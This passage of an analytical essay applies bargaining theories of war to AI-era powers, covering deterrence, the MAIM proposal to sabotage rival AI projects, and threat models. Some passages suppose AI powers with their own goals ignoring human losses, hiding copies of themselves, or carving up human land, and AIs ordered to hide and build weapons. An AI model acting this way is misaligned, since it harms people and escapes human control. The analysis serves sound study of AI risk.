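to A, which is more than 62 once q is above 60%. If A is 70% sure, it demands 70 and can expect 64 instead of 62. To gain those 2 points, it accepts a 30% chance of a war that would cost the two sides 12 between them. Nobody has miscalculated.

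A needs to be surer that B will give in if a war would do A more damage. If the damage were 100 points, A would demand 70 only when it was about 93% sure, and if the damage were 1,000, only when it was 99.2% sure. More destructive weapons make A more careful, but A will still accept a risk of up to 0.8% for a chance at 8 more points. If one such crisis arose every century at that level of risk, and humanity could not recover from any resulting war, humanity would have only about a one in three chance of lasting 125 centuries.

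A could ask B what its cost is, but B would say 2 whether or not that was true. Fearon proves that an announcement that costs nothing to make changes neither A's demand nor the chance of war. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, its secretary of state had cabled London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

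A signal is more convincing if a less determined power would not want to send it. Mobilising troops or stationing them abroad can be convincing in this way, but often because it makes war more likely, a risk such a power would avoid. A power may even fight a losing war to show others that it is hard to subjugate, as Fearon suggests Finland did against the Soviet Union. This motive is probably stronger when there are many powers, because more of them learn from each concession.

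Powers can also disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If A puts its own chance of winning at 80% and B puts its own at 60%, A will insist on at least 70 and B on at least 50, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120%. Rational powers with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so they can disagree only if one has information the other lacks. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between humans and AIs. AI capabilities are hard to measure, since satellites can find a data centre but can't detect how capable the AI inside it is. The weapons would also be new, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently.

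Superintelligent powers might judge their relative strength better than human governments do. When a rival refuses to back down, a rational government should suspect that the rival is stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had revised their chances of victory this way, though they often revised their view of a rival's willingness to fight. This suggests that many human disagreements about strength come from poor reasoning, which better minds could correct.

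### Proving a fact without giving away a secret

In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Russia refused Japan's repeated offers of compromise. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe claims without evidence, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

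In the running example, suppose B has a secret weapon that cuts A's true chance of winning to 0.3, while A still believes its chance is 0.6. B will let A have at most 40, and A will take no less than 50. If B reveals the weapon, A counters it, its chance of winning returns to 0.6, and B loses its advantage.

AIs might be able to escape this trap by disclosing facts selectively. B could place a copy of its war-planning AI, together with its military records, in a sealed computer that both sides had inspected. The copy would answer one question agreed in advance, such as A's chance of winning, and the computer would then erase the copy. A might learn that its chance was 0.3, but it would learn nothing about the weapon. A human general who knew enough to answer the question would still know the secret afterwards and could be bribed or interrogated.

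If B can prove a fact, A can also learn from B's silence. Suppose the powers usually settle in the middle of the bargaining range. B gets 44 if its cost of war is 2 and it can prove this, but 40 if its cost is 10. If its cost is 2, B has a reason to offer proof, so A can treat a refusal as a sign that the cost is 10.

B may still withhold its cost if A could exploit the information, for instance by raising its demand to 70 on learning that the cost is high. Conditional disclosure is meant to solve this problem. B reveals its cost only if A has already bound itself to a particular response, such as taking 56 if the cost is 2 and 60 if it is 10.

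The scheme is a kind of conditional commitment, in which each agent commits to an action that depends on what the others commit to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) traces the idea to Kalai and colleagues (2010). It objects that the version developed by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) requires agents to reveal their models' source code, which may be impractical. Revealing the code lets each side check that the other's agent will do what it has promised.

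Rival superpowers could not rely on code inspection alone. Power B could show power A a harmless copy of its AI with doctored records while a different system ran its armed forces. Even genuine code might reveal the AI's intentions without revealing how many drones B has hidden. If A's AI were much more capable than B's, it might also learn far more from the inspection than B had agreed to show. Inspection therefore depends on A being able to bind itself to the agreed limits, and powers that can do that reliably have already solved the commitment problem, the harder of the two problems Fearon describes.

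### Promises that a stronger power would not keep

Powell thinks that theorists have relied too heavily on hidden information to explain war. After a few years of civil war, the two sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Before the Second World War, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Better information would not have produced a deal, because Britain would not have accepted the terms that would have satisfied him.

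Now suppose that A and B know everything about each other. The prize is worth 100 in each of six periods, and a war in the first period settles who gets it in all six. A would win a war in the first period with probability 0.6, and a war in any later period with probability 0.9. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 10.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 600 − 10 = 230. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 in the first period. After that, B would gain only 0.1 × 500 − 10 = 40 by fighting, and A will offer only that much if it sets the terms. B can therefore expect at most 140 from peace, so it fights. Even if B were the better negotiator later on, it could get at most 160 in total, because A could expect 440 of the remaining 500 by going to war.

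A expects 350 from the war, so an agreement giving A 360 and B 240 over the six periods would leave both better off. But A would have to hand over 28 in each of the last five periods, when B could force A to give it at most 12. A may sincerely want to make this promise and still be unable to make it believable. As Fearon points out, the declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

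The speed of the shift matters more than its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in five equal steps instead of one, B would never have a reason to fight. A could give B 70 in the first period, then 58, 46, 34 and 22, and nothing in the last. These amounts add up to 230, which is what B could have expected from war at the start. B would still end up weak, but A could offer it enough at each step to keep the peace. With a single jump and A setting the terms, peace survives only if A's chance rises no higher than 0.72.

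Powell's general version has no final period. If war destroys a fraction d of everything the powers could ever divide, and they care almost as much about the future as the present, they are sure to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the sudden change in the odds.

| Share of the whole future prize that war destroys | Sudden shift in the odds needed to cause war |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 percentage point |
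| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 25% | 33 percentage points |
| 50% or more | No possible shift is enough |

Patience, which helps cooperation in many other settings, makes the problem worse here. To a power that cares equally about ten thousand centuries, a war that ruins one of them destroys only 0.01% of the prize, so a shift in power of 0.01 percentage points could be enough to start it. A war that would permanently destroy half the future could not start this way. Shifts in power are therefore most likely to cause wars that the attacker expects the world to recover from, though the attacker may be wrong.

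### Striking first and giving ground

A surprise attack can create the same problem without any change in technology. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and 45% if B does, and that fighting loses each side the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake. A then needs at least 65% of the stakes to hold back, while B will leave it no more than 55%. Both would be better off with peace than war, but no split gives both enough to hold back.

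Powell shows that a first-strike advantage also involves a shift in power, because a side that negotiates for another day gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that the temptation to strike first is often enough to cause a war on its own. The European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons, even though their leaders believed strongly in attacking first. He thinks it more plausible that the temptation narrows the bargaining range and makes other disputes harder to settle.

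Concessions can also shift power if the prize is a source of strength. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Computing power may be this kind of prize, since a power that gives up chips is less able to resist the next demand.

Such concessions do not have to end in war. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which the stronger side keeps asking for more and the weaker side keeps yielding, but they never fight as long as each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession changes those odds sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Two AI powers might therefore find it easier to bargain over a thousand shipments of chips than over the only factory able to make them.

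### Reassuring rivals during fast growth

AI could shift power further and faster than anything before it. If the first power to build superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could hold it to the treaties it had signed. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to go to war or sabotage its AI projects while they still could. Some might be willing to let it build superintelligence if they could be sure that it would not use its lead against them.

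Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could provide this assurance. They use "trampling" for an attack on another country's survival, and "restraint" for a policy of not trampling rivals even when doing so would be easy. A commitment to restraint faces two obstacles. Any penalty that seems large now may seem trivial to a state that dominates the world, and the people who make the promise may lose office or change their minds once they have that much power.

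A leading power cannot easily prove its good intentions by spending money. A costly gesture is convincing only if an insincere state would not pay for it. But a leader that secretly plans to dominate its rivals will pay at least as much to look harmless as a restrained one would, because it gains more from avoiding a preventive war. The same is true of costs spread over many years, if the leader must pay them however it uses its lead.

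Penalties for breaking the promise are better in principle. A public pledge puts a government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would recover if it kept its word and lose if it did not. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination and be held where a dominant United States could not seize it.

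More ambitiously, the United States could make trampling impossible by building AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. Patell and Guest call these measures foreclosure guarantees. They acknowledge that developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and that rivals would have to check the systems they know about and confirm that there are no secret ones. An AI that only did ordinary research might also still invent something that its owner could turn into a weapon.

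AI systems also help build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next. That would mean deliberately making AI hard to correct, which is dangerous if the AI has other flaws. The same technique could also lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

One near-term proposal combines several weaker measures. Regular diplomacy would give rivals up-to-date evidence about American intentions. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Mechanisms in AI chips might stop anyone from training systems with certain capabilities, but could take several years to develop.

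None of this would satisfy a rival that was certain it would otherwise be trampled. Patell and Guest's best argument is that rivals will not be certain. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it to trample them. They may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise only has to hold until then.

In the six-period example, suppose B thinks that A's chance of winning will jump to 0.9 with probability s, and will otherwise stay at 0.6. The most that B can expect from waiting is 290 − 150s, so it fights only if s is above 40%. If B gives each of the three things it might doubt a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is 34%, and B waits. If B were instead 90% sure that A would abuse its lead, the chance would be 44%, and B would fight. Modest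 reassurance could therefore prevent a war, but only while the other doubts remain. Once A's lead is obvious to everyone, B's decision depends almost entirely on whether it trusts A.

A rising power could also give away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make similar gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. Fearon's model explains why this could be in the rising state's interest. An AI leader could share its models or computing power, or accept a cap on further improvements, as Goldstein proposes for AIs that might otherwise go to war with humans. Powers would accept a cap more readily if it applied to everyone, but they would trust it less if anyone could break it in secret.

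### Whether maturity ends the shifts

At technological maturity, no power can invent a weapon that its rivals could not also have, which removes the most alarming source of sudden shifts in the balance of power. But the approach to maturity may be the most dangerous time. A power that gets there a year before the others has a year to use everything physics allows against rivals that cannot do the same.

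Mature powers can still grow at different rates. Suppose two powers start out equal, each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined resources, and A grows 2% a year faster than B. After 35 years, A is twice as large as B and its chance of winning has risen from 50% to 67%. That shift averages only about half a percentage point a year, so A can make enough concessions along the way to keep B from attacking, especially if superintelligent negotiators can revise the terms every day.

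Growth could be much faster if mature technology includes factories that build more factories. If A's industry doubles every month and B's every two months, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 89% in half a year. This requires no new invention, only unused matter and energy and a head start in exploiting them. Such shifts end when the powers have claimed all the resources within reach or agreed how to divide them. An early agreement on who may expand where could therefore do as much for peace as an agreement on weapons.

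Politics can shift the balance of power faster still. Suppose two of three equally strong powers announce a permanent union. The third will soon face a rival twice as strong as itself, so it has a reason to attack before the union takes effect. The other two therefore have a reason to plan the union in secret. A coup or a change in an AI's goals could upset the balance in the same way.

The powers would also need to know that technology had matured. If A suspects that B has made one last breakthrough, A has the same reason to strike early as if B really had, and B cannot easily prove that it has found nothing. Maturity would probably remove the largest shifts in power and slow the rest, but eliminating the risk of war would also require stable alliances and some trust in rivals' honesty.

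### The cost of staying armed

Powers in a stable balance may still want to fight if keeping the balance is expensive. In Powell's model, each power divides its resources between consumption and weapons. If two very patient powers must spend 20% of their combined output on deterring each other forever, at least one would rather fight a war that permanently destroys less than 20% of that output, because the winner could stop paying for most of its army. If a surprise attack improves the attacker's odds, one power may prefer war even when it destroys somewhat more than 20%.

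In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to keep up its deterrent indefinitely, the cost might "drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. He asked whether the country's duty to future generations might require it to start a war at the best moment. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but worried about paying for it forever.

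*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) finds a feedback loop in a model where two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The more a state spends on deterring its rival, the less it has left to enjoy in peacetime, so peace is worth less to it. Its rival then has to arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the rival as well. The states can agree to limit their arms, but only to levels that do not make an attack worthwhile.

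This cause of war could last as long as the rivalry does, because it does not need a technology race, a secret or a shift in power. Its strength depends on how much deterrence costs once technology matures. If a few hidden weapons are enough to deter an attack, the burden might be a fraction of a percent of output, and almost any war would be worse than bearing it. If security requires matching a rival machine for machine, the burden could take up most of the economy. In that case, a treaty that let the powers disarm safely would save money and also weaken the motive for war, because peace would be worth more to each of them.

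### Wars that cost their authors little

All these arguments assume that war harms the powers that start it. Spite weakens that assumption. Suppose that each power values one unit of its rival's loss as much as half a unit of its own gain. In the original example, the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If each values its rival's loss as much as its own gain, both will accept only an exact 60–40 split, and if they are any more spiteful, no split is acceptable to both. If only A is spiteful, some range always remains, because B will still make concessions to avoid war.

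Full mutual spite seems unlikely in AIs trained to be useful, but an AI that had learned mainly from zero-sum contests might acquire some. Even mild spite on both sides would make wars from other causes more likely. It would narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, so a smaller shift in power or disagreement about strength could eliminate that range.

Machine armies have a similar effect. A power that fights with robots loses no soldiers and may face little protest at home. If each side lost 1 instead of 10 by fighting, the range of acceptable deals would run only from 59 to 61, and no deal would be possible if the powers' estimates of their own chances of victory added up to more than 102 percent. However, war between machines would still destroy factories, data centres and power plants, which superintelligent powers might consider their most valuable possessions.

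The people or AIs who decide on war may also escape its costs even when their country does not. Fearon sets this cause aside to study states that act as a single person, but stresses that it is very important in practice. Powell models one form of it. Suppose that a government takes everything its country has while it stays in office, and has a 50% chance of staying if it keeps the peace but a 70% chance if it wins a war. The prize is again 100, the country has a 60% chance of victory, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. The government then needs a peaceful share of at least 76 to make up for its lower chance of staying in power in peacetime, while the rival will give up no more than 64. Under these assumptions, war becomes unavoidable once victory would raise the government's chance of survival from 50% to about 60%. A ruler whose machines do the fighting, the policing and most of the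 work might care even less about the population's losses.

AI powers with goals of their own might not count human losses at all. Suppose a war would inflict a loss of 1 on each of two AIs and 1,000 on humanity. If the AIs ignored the human losses, the bargaining range would be only 2 wide, and they would be far more likely to end up outside it by mistake than two governments that had to answer for the dead. If each AI gave human losses 1% of the weight it gave its own, it would count its total loss as 11, and the range would be 22 wide. Even slight concern for people could therefore make peace between such powers much easier to keep.

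However, that concern would also have to shape the terms of the peace. Two AIs that avoided war by dividing up the land people live on would still have harmed humanity.

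## Deterrence during an AI race and after technology matures

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. If war is ruinous enough, even a power that distrusts its rival's promises or fears being overtaken will choose peace. A power can deter by denial, making an attack likely to fail, or by punishment, threatening retaliation that would outweigh the gains from even a successful attack. Nuclear powers rely mostly on punishment, because nobody can reliably stop nuclear missiles.

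### The second strike and the threat that leaves something to chance

The threat of punishment deters an attack only if the victim would still have weapons afterward. A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate devastatingly after absorbing an attack, and missile submarines are the usual example. A country whose bombers all sit on three known airfields lacks this ability, so it has to launch at the first warning or risk losing all its bombers. That gives its rival a reason to strike before it can launch. A few submarines that nobody can find remove both the country's need to launch early and its rival's reason to strike first.

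In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme. Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill matter most. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, won by the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war.

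The economist Thomas Schelling explained how anyone can bid in such an auction. No government can credibly promise to destroy itself over a distant city, because when the moment came it would prefer to lose the city. But it can start something that it does not fully control, such as a military alert or a clash between troops, and let the danger grow. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It works if

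p × C > G

where p is the chance that the rival's next move leads to war, C is what war would cost the rival, and G is what the rival hopes to gain. If p were zero, the threat would have no effect.

Suppose two powers, A and B, dispute an island worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. A will accept up to a 1% risk of war for the island, and B up to 3%. If the tension rises in small steps, A gives up when the total risk reaches about 1%, and B keeps the island. Ten such crises in a century would carry a nearly 10% chance of war. If each side would lose 10,000 instead, A would give up at 0.01%, and the ten crises would carry about a 0.1% chance of war.

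### Whether the risk can reach zero

In principle, the risk could be zero even if Schelling's point holds. A threat that always works is never carried out, so p matters only once someone attacks or pushes too far. If A had known B's limit, it would have given up the island at the start. Powers run these risks because they are unsure of each other's limits, so superintelligent powers that could prove how much they cared about an island might have far fewer crises.

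Accidental war would still be possible, because a power that is ready to retaliate against an attack might also retaliate against a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong. Suppose a power faces 20 serious false alarms a century. If it has to launch before the missiles land, and it mistakes one false alarm in a thousand for a real attack, its chance of starting a war by accident is 2% per century. If its weapons can survive an attack, it can wait to see whether anything explodes. If waiting cuts its error rate to one in a million, the chance falls to 0.002% per century, and humanity would have a 98% chance of avoiding an accidental war through a thousand centuries of such alarms.

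A power with a secure second strike can also wait before retaliating. If a rival would gain 10 from an attack but lose 1,000 from retaliation, even a 1% chance of retaliation cancels the expected gain. The defender could therefore require several independent confirmations before firing, even if this meant failing to retaliate against half of real attacks. More destructive weapons make such caution easier, but any accident would do more damage.

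Governments might choose to automate retaliation instead. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every state would keep humans in control. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggest that automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. For a state that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war, automation is a dangerous substitute for a secure second strike.

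Deterrence could therefore bring the risk very low, but probably not to zero. Someone could fake an attack, a commander could act without orders, or a real nuclear accident could look like sabotage. How close the risk gets to zero depends mainly on whether each power can still retaliate after a first strike.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, lists several ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. New sensors could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines. AI could find every mobile missile launcher on land, or improve missile defences enough to stop retaliation. It could also generate deceptions so elaborate that a government would not know what was happening to its forces.

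Fearon thinks that even superintelligent AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that the attacker could never fully rehearse. If a defender has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is only about 13%. Raising that to 99% would require a 99.995% chance of destroying each weapon.

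The defender can also make its submarines harder to find. It can build decoys, and it can choose the submarines' routes by tossing coins. Even a superintelligent attacker could not predict those routes without information it does not have. Fearon draws on the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. If the oceans did become transparent, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior.

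The 13% figure holds only if each weapon survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the command system could disable all 200 at once. Fearon replies that governments can isolate these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now, and that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's officers or leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's main worry. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to set limits on what a superintelligence could do. They suggest that humans speculating about whether one could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

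A superintelligence could not predict choices made by coin toss any better than a human general could, and Fearon is probably right that careful powers could keep the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack in the long run. The more worrying period is the months or years when one side has a new capability and the other has not yet adapted. Countermeasures can be dangerous too. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities and leave them there. This would restore deterrence, but an accident, a thief or a false order could set off the bombs. Fearon also considers missiles that take no instructions after launch, which would prevent anyone from commandeering them but also from recalling them.

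Leaders could also be wrong about what AI can do. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe. A government that wrongly thought its submarines were about to become detectable might strike while it still could. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns of an "imperative to strike first". Fearon considers a planned attack without a preceding crisis unlikely, but thinks a crisis in which each side fears the other's first strike is more plausible.

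### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to stop any state from getting a disarming capability. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tries to build an AI that could give it a strategic monopoly, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, no state makes a serious attempt. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the leading AI powers are already in this situation and need only recognise and maintain it.

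The sabotage could start with spying and move up a ladder:

- covert measures, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- missile strikes on those sites
- attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that hacking would usually be enough. They doubt that a state could protect its project by burying it, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and remain vulnerable to insiders and hackers throughout.

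MAIM can work only if each power can see what its rivals are building and distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a service that runs chatbots. It must also be able to disable a rival's project in time, and the rival must know this. Both sides also have to understand the escalation ladder well enough that neither mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends placing data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, keeping chips away from smugglers, and allowing inspections, perhaps by AIs that report only whether a site breaks the rules.

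The proposal soon attracted critics. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote a commentary questioning its comparison with the nuclear balance. Much of the difficulty is that MAIM threatens a milder punishment than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attacker risks losing its cities, so even a small chance of retaliation deters it. A state whose AI project fails mainly loses the project. If the project costs 1 and success is worth 50, it is worth attempting unless rivals can stop it more than 98% of the time. Threatening other targets would strengthen the deterrent but would also bring back the danger of a wider war.

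A good moment to intervene may also be hard to find. Early on, a project looks harmless, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over it. They think war is most likely once an AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, but by then sabotage might come too late. Rivals could also mistake a harmless project for a threat, and one rival's mistake is enough to put the project in danger. If five rivals each independently had a 10% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a project was a bid for dominance, there would be a 41% chance each year that at least one of them did. Better inspections would reduce such mistakes, and *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the fear of sabotage to make states accept inspections.

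Fearon's argument undermines the rationale for MAIM. If the first state to build superintelligence could not escape nuclear retaliation, losing the race would not be fatal, and rivals would have little reason to risk war to avoid losing. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, because nobody knows what anyone else has. A stalemate that postpones superintelligence would prolong that period. Brundage, by contrast, thinks speed is the danger, because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety, so he would prefer a slower race.

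*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war as one of several catastrophes that a race makes more likely. It argues that states should stop seeing the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. In the paper's version of that view, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Suppose that each racer also creates a danger, such as losing control of its AI, that lowers each state's payoff by 1.5 on average. A state that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would have had by holding back. But if it is sure that its rival will race, it still does better to race too, since it gets −1 instead of −1.5.

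In that case, neither state wants to race unless it expects the other to, so reassurance may help as much as threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation but allow that carefully designed deterrence might help. The inspection and transparency measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* would support both reassurance and deterrence, and seem to be its most useful part.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the alternatives to MAIM are worse. They expect a voluntary pause to collapse because neither side could verify it, and they expect a national project aimed at global dominance to provoke the attacks it was meant to make irrelevant. They say the standoff is not meant to last for decades. MAIM is therefore a plan for getting through the race, and it offers little help with the thousands of centuries afterwards.

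### Attack and defence in mature technology

The offence–defence balance describes how much an attacker must invest to overcome a defender when both sides use their resources well. It helps to determine whether a world at technological maturity would be calm or dangerous, and nobody knows which side it will favour. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the balance changes as both sides invest more, rather than classing weapons as offensive or defensive. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, they found that growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

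For example, a piece of software might have 20 hidden flaws. The attacker and the defender both search for them and are equally likely to find any given flaw. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
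| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The attacker usually finds no flaws when neither side searches hard, and when both search very hard, the defender has already repaired almost all of them. Similarly, a defender can hold every stretch of a long border against invasion only if its army is large enough. If AI multiplies effort on both sides, the world might pass through a dangerous middle period before reaching a safer one.

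The pattern depends on the defender having a limited number of gaps to close. Software that changes every day keeps gaining new flaws, and a new airborne disease can reach anyone. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. He adds that cyberattacks could make any power less confident that a complex operation would work, which might discourage all of them from starting one.

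In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb that almost anyone could make at home. Another is a "safe first strike", a technology that would let a power destroy its rivals without suffering much in return. Each government would then have to fear that the others would use it first, even if none of them wanted war. Nuclear weapons might have created this situation if they had been much easier to find and destroy.

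Garfinkel and Dafoe's result does not rule out successful attacks, because their models describe two kinds of conflict and mature technology will give attackers many more to choose from. If there were ten independent ways to attack, and a defender had a 99% chance of stopping each one, a rival able to try all ten would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Growing investment could block nine of them and leave the tenth open.

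For deterrence to be stable once technology matures, every power would need a way to strike back that no possible sensor or weapon could entirely remove. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons gives some reason to expect this, since hiding a small object on a large planet is easier than searching the planet. These forces would also have to be cheap, because a power that finds deterrence too expensive may prefer war. If these conditions held, a rival that grew faster would gain little from its extra strength, and uneven growth would be a much weaker motive for war.

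Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. A missile can be traced to its launch site, but it might not be obvious who made an engineered plague. A power that expected to stay anonymous would have little reason to fear retaliation. Mueller sees the same problem with sabotage and assassination.

Punishment must also threaten something that the attacker values. Human governments value their cities, where their leaders also live. An AI power might care mainly about its goals and keep copies of itself and its factories in secret places. Destroying its largest data centre might then be only a temporary setback. To deter it, a rival would have to be able to set back its goals by more than the attack could advance them. This might be possible if the goals needed resources that both sides could reach.

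Finally, deterrence would require that no small group be able to do what a great power can. Fearon thinks the most worrying effect of advanced AI would be to put biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons within reach of individuals and terrorists. Retaliation does not deter people who want to die or cannot be found, so policing would be needed alongside a balance among the powers.

### Ten powers and forty-five pairs

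Ten powers form 45 pairs, compared with 190 for twenty. If each pair again has an independent 0.01% chance per century of starting an irrecoverable war, the total risk is about 0.45% per century. Humanity would then have roughly a 1% chance of surviving a thousand centuries. With only two powers and the same risk per pair, the chance would be 90%.

As long as each pair's own risk stays at 0.01%, correlation between the pairs cannot raise the total risk above 0.45%. The total would be lower if wars tended to break out together, for example because the same crisis divided everyone. If either every pair fought or none did, it would be only 0.01%. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly the highest possible total.

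The weaker assumption is that each pair of powers would be as dangerous among many powers as on its own. Among ten powers, one that arms itself against a rival may frighten the other eight, and the victim of a secret attack would have nine suspects. A third power may gain from starting a war between two others, for instance by faking messages or disguising a strike. A war between two powers may also weaken both and tempt a third to attack the winner. But having more powers could also protect them. One reader of Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) argued that more nuclear powers have meant more deterrence, because an aggressor faces a natural alliance of everyone else. Still, for ten powers to be as safe as two, the average pair would have to be 45 times safer.

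The nuclear record gives some support to both sides. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, but most pairs, such as Britain and Israel, have no serious quarrel. Most of the danger comes from a few pairs, including India and Pakistan, and the United States and Russia. A tenth power might add little danger if it had no enemies, but could add a great deal if it claimed territory held by two of the others.

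### If controllable AI spreads

Herd's essay argues that the number of powers could rise until disaster is almost certain, even if developers learn to make AI obey. He expects the first highly capable systems to follow the orders of whoever controls them, because this is easier to achieve than aligning AI with humanity's values and suits the people in charge. He thinks that unless progress is very sudden, the first such AI will probably not perform a "pivotal act" to stop anyone else from building one. That would take sabotage followed by constant monitoring, and it could fail or lead to nuclear war. More and more people would then control AIs that could improve themselves. Any of these people could order their AI to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, and design new weapons until an attack was likely to work. Herd believes the first to do this would probably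 win, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma played once, with ever more players.

This argument depends heavily on the number of controllers. If each has an independent 1% chance of giving that order, the chance that none of them gives it is about 95% with five controllers and 37% with a hundred.

One reader saw a contradiction, because if striking first wins, then a pivotal act is feasible, and if a pivotal act is too difficult, the first attacker cannot stop newcomers either. Another reader replied that an act can succeed and still be very difficult, so governments might put it off until the only way left to do it was extremely bloody. A further objection was that every controller would have superhuman advice, and an AI that foresaw a winner-takes-all contest ending in disaster would presumably warn against it, though this would only help controllers who wanted to survive, not one who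 hoped to win.

Others doubted that attack is so much easier than defence. One thought that biotechnology came closest to Herd's picture, but saw no reason to think that everything else did. Herd's essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, cites a more careful version of the argument by Eli Tyre, in which a pivotal act is needed only if two conditions hold. Wars between powerful AIs would have to end up being fought with a technology that favours the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone would have to be able to develop it cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds both conditions plausible because attackers need only one kind of weapon that meets them and can be expected to look for it. The essay quotes this reasoning with approval.

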